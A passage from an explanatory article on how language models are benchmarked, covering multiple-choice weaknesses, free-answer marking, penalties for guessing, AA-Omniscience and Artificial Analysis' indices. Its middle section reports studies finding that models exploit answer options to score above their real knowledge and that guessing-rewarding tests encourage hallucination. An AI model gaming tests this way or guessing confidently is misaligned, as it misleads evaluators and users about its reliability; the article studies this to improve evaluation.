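The larger difficulty is that many questions need their options. "Which of the following is correct?" makes no sense without them, and other questions have several good answers unless the options rule some out. To find usable questions in MMLU-Pro, the researchers had DeepSeek-V3 rate how well each one could be answered without its options, which left about 5,500 of some 12,000. They then took 800 of these and kept the 493 that both human markers considered specific and limited to one answer. From GPQA Diamond they kept 126 of 198. In MMLU-Pro, law, history and psychology lost the most questions, so a free-answer version tests a different mix of subjects, with more calculation, and its scores are not comparable with those for the full set.

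Chandak and colleagues think it would be easier to write new questions with short, indisputable answers than to write better distractors. Such questions work for facts and calculations. For summaries, translations and proofs, where no single reference answer is enough, they suggest detailed marking criteria, and for code, they suggest running the program.

Exact matching, the older way to mark free answers, also has problems. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with HELM's and found an average correlation of only 0.25 on four free-answer tests marked this way, compared with 0.74 on ten other shared tests, including the multiple-choice ones. Different prompts probably caused the low agreement by changing how models formatted their answers.

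### Reasoning before and after seeing the options

Chandak and colleagues compared tests with and without options. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, also varied when the options appeared. They ran 27 models on 15 benchmarks. In one version the model saw the options before it started reasoning. In another it reasoned from the question alone, then saw the options and chose one.

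Raman and colleagues compared each multiple-choice score with what the model should get if it used the options only for blind guessing. A model that answers 60% of the questions correctly without options should score 70% if it guesses the rest from four options. If it scores 90%, the other 20 points came from the options. They call this excess exploitation.

Most models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. Nearly all the reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering, scored above 90% with options. OpenAI's o3 scored highest without options, at 77%, which left it little room to gain from seeing them. Working out an answer and then picking the closest option explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model succeeded with options and failed without them.

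The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Raman and colleagues marked free answers with a program that looked for the expected number, formula or text. They dropped questions whose gold answer the program could not mark, but it could still reject a correct answer that was worded differently. Strict marking may therefore account for some of the 30 to 40 point gap, especially in tests with verbal answers. Chandak and colleagues used a matcher that could recognise a paraphrase, so the drop of more than 20 points they found on GPQA Diamond is better evidence.

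When models without built-in reasoning worked through the question before seeing the options, and then had to answer with a single letter, their multiple-choice scores were a good guide to their free answers. Reasoning models are harder to restrict in this way because they start reasoning again once the options appear. To disrupt that second round of reasoning, the researchers replaced one option with a version of "none of the above", which was the right answer a quarter of the time on four-option questions. Most models lost between 2 and 15 points. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 identified only 58% of the cases where the right answer was missing. It seldom chose "none of the above" when the right answer was there, so its main error was accepting a wrong option.

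Harder distractors did not reliably prevent models from guessing the answer from the options alone. Most models guessed less accurately this way on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, but reasoning models guessed better on MMLU-Pro than other models did on MMLU. This is compatible with the classifier results above, since additional machine-written distractors provide more cues to a model trained on them, even if most models without that training don't use those cues.

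Answer options can also lower a model's score. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) removed them from HiToM, a test of what characters in a story believe about each other's beliefs. Reasoning models then did much better. When given options, they had tended to look for reasons to support one instead of following the story step by step. A small Qwen3 model without reasoning fell from 55.7% to 51.0% when the options were removed. A multiple-choice score can therefore be too low as well as too high, and adjusting every score by the same amount would not correct this.

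Raman and colleagues recommend reporting the reasoning and the choice separately. They also want questions that make sense without answer options, so that researchers can run each question both with and without them.

### Penalties for guessing

Tests can still reward guessing when the options are removed. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai of OpenAI and three colleagues, compares two imaginary models with the same knowledge. One says "I don't know" when unsure, and the other always guesses. If a right answer earns a point and everything else earns nothing, the model that guesses scores higher, and companies that train for high scores will favour guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper lists give no credit for "I don't know", and several of those nine use free answers or code.

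Kalai and his colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the prompt. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose chance of being right is p can expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. The traditional exam deduction of a third of a point on a four-option test corresponds to a threshold of only 25%, so anyone who can rule out a single option still gains by guessing.

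They would add such penalties to the main benchmarks instead of creating more special tests for hallucination (plausible but false statements). A separate test has little influence if the best-known benchmarks still reward guessing. In the article's later version, published in *Nature* in May 2026 (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*), they call tests that state their penalties "open rubric" evaluations. Stating the penalty also lets researchers check whether a model becomes more cautious as the penalty for mistakes increases.

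### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares models, built a free-answer test on this idea in November 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the company kept those that were hard for leading models. Models have no web access and are prompted to answer only if they are confident.

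A Google model then marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. In one example, a question about the energy content of a kind of coal coke requires an answer to one decimal place, so "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. The company chose this model because its marks matched people's more closely than those of the other models tried.

The main score, the Omniscience Index, is

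100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions.

A wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. The hallucination rate is a separate figure. It counts wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model did not get fully right:

incorrect / (partly correct + incorrect + not attempted).

The table gives some results from the launch. The share of wrong answers, the last two index scores and the first hallucination rate were calculated from the published figures.

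| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | about 49% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 39% | 49% | 81% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | about −6 |

GPT-5 answered more than twice as many questions correctly as Claude 4.5 Haiku but had a lower index because it guessed so often. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, partly because the questions chosen were hard. A model that answered nothing would have scored zero and come fourth, but every model attempted at least 42% of the questions.

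The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it describes only what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. A model that gets 95% of questions right and 3% wrong has a rate of 60%, although few of its answers are false. The rate therefore needs to appear next to the accuracy.

### The Intelligence Index in late 2026

Artificial Analysis also combines several tests into a single score, the Intelligence Index. In November 2025 the index had ten tests, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, but a year later it included neither. By 1 November 2026, Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* was using scores from version 5.0, which has nine tests, none of them multiple-choice. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives the weight of each test and what it requires.

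| Test | Weight | What the model produces |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | files for office projects |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | actions in business software |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | a free answer about a long document |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | changes to existing code |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | completed computer tasks |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | completed scientific computing tasks |
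| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | numbers, formulas or short programs |
| AA-Omniscience | 15% | short free answers |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | free answers |

Practical work with tools or code, in the first two tests and the three coding and terminal tests, makes up 60% of the score. HLE-Diamond consists of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. A language model compares each answer with the reference answer, as in answer matching.

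The company now lists MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond as legacy tests. The list also includes MATH-500 and AIME 2025, two mathematics tests with free answers, and LiveCodeBench, in which models write programs. The company dropped multiple choice from its index along with other tests that no longer separated the best models well, so the format was probably only one of the reasons.

The index no longer uses AA-Omniscience's original formula. Accuracy now counts for 10% of the total, and the share of unknown questions on which a model avoids a wrong answer counts for 5%. The new weights still discourage guessing. If a model gets half the questions right, a quarter wrong and declines the rest, answering one more raises its score on average only if that answer is more than two-thirds likely to be right.

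### Where the format survives

Artificial Analysis still runs two multiple-choice tests outside the index, Global-MMLU-Lite for several languages and MMMU-Pro for images. Fixed options make both tests easier to mark. A marker doesn't have to judge the wording of an answer in Swahili, and a question about a picture can have one agreed answer even if people would describe the picture differently.

The format also remains useful for small or partly trained models that can't yet write a usable answer. Gu and colleagues tested a model throughout its training and found that the cloze format can show progress before the model learns to answer with letters. Developers choosing training data need that early signal more than a realistic test of conversation.

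Multiple choice is used most directly in software that has to choose from a list. Artificial Analysis calls such systems decision models. Given a customer's complaint about failed payments, a decision model might have to choose among the billing, technical and account teams, decide whether the message is urgent and rate how upset the customer is. It gives a probability for every option in a single step, without writing any text, which makes it fast and cheap to run.

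Artificial Analysis tests these systems with its Decision Index. Version 2.1 gives 30% of the weight to decisions and facts drawn from CVs, receipts, invoices and research papers, and 10% to choosing when to use a software tool. The other four parts count for 15% each: judgements about workplace documents, a test of consistency, a multiple-choice version of AA-Omniscience, and the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which now include an option to decline.

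For most of these tests, each question earns

50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²)

points, where p is the probability the model gives its chosen answer, and c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At p = 0.9, a right answer earns 50 × (2 − 0.01) = 99.5 and a wrong one earns 50 × (1 − 0.81) = 9.5. At p = 0.5, the scores are 87.5 and 37.5. Confidence therefore adds a little to a right answer and takes a lot from a wrong one.

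A model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. If that chance is q and the model reports p, its expected score is 50 × (1 + 2pq − p²), which is highest when p = q. A model that is right 70% of the time averages 74.5 points if it reports 0.7, 72.5 if it reports 0.9, and 70 if it reports 1. Guessing blindly among four options and reporting 0.25 averages about 53 points. An average below 50 is a sign of serious overconfidence.

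The formula is also closely related to the penalties Kalai and his colleagues proposed. Artificial Analysis describes its score as the average payoff, over every possible threshold t, to a company that accepts the model's answer only when p is above t and otherwise sends the question to someone else. At each threshold, the penalty for a wrong answer is t/(1 − t) times the reward for a right one, so the average covers both companies that can tolerate mistakes and companies that can't.

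The consistency test, AA-Symmetry, addresses the problem of option order by asking each question in several forms, with the options moved or reworded or the question negated. If the model's preferred answer changes, the question scores 0. Otherwise, the test corrects the probability of that answer in each form for chance, using the same formula as for accuracies, and subtracts the range of the results from 1. Suppose a model gives the same answer to three forms of a four-option question, with probabilities of 0.85, 0.775 and 0.70. After the correction these are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The range is 0.2, so the question scores 0.8. Older checks looked only at whether the choice changed, but this one also penalises a model that keeps its answer while giving it a much lower probability in some forms. It doesn't check whether the answer is right, so a model that gives the same wrong answer with the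 same probability in every form gets full marks on this part of the index.

Models are also inconsistent on questions with free answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on elementary tasks with short free answers, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The tasks came in groups of four closely related versions. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single attempts, but on average they were consistently right on only 85.8% of the groups.
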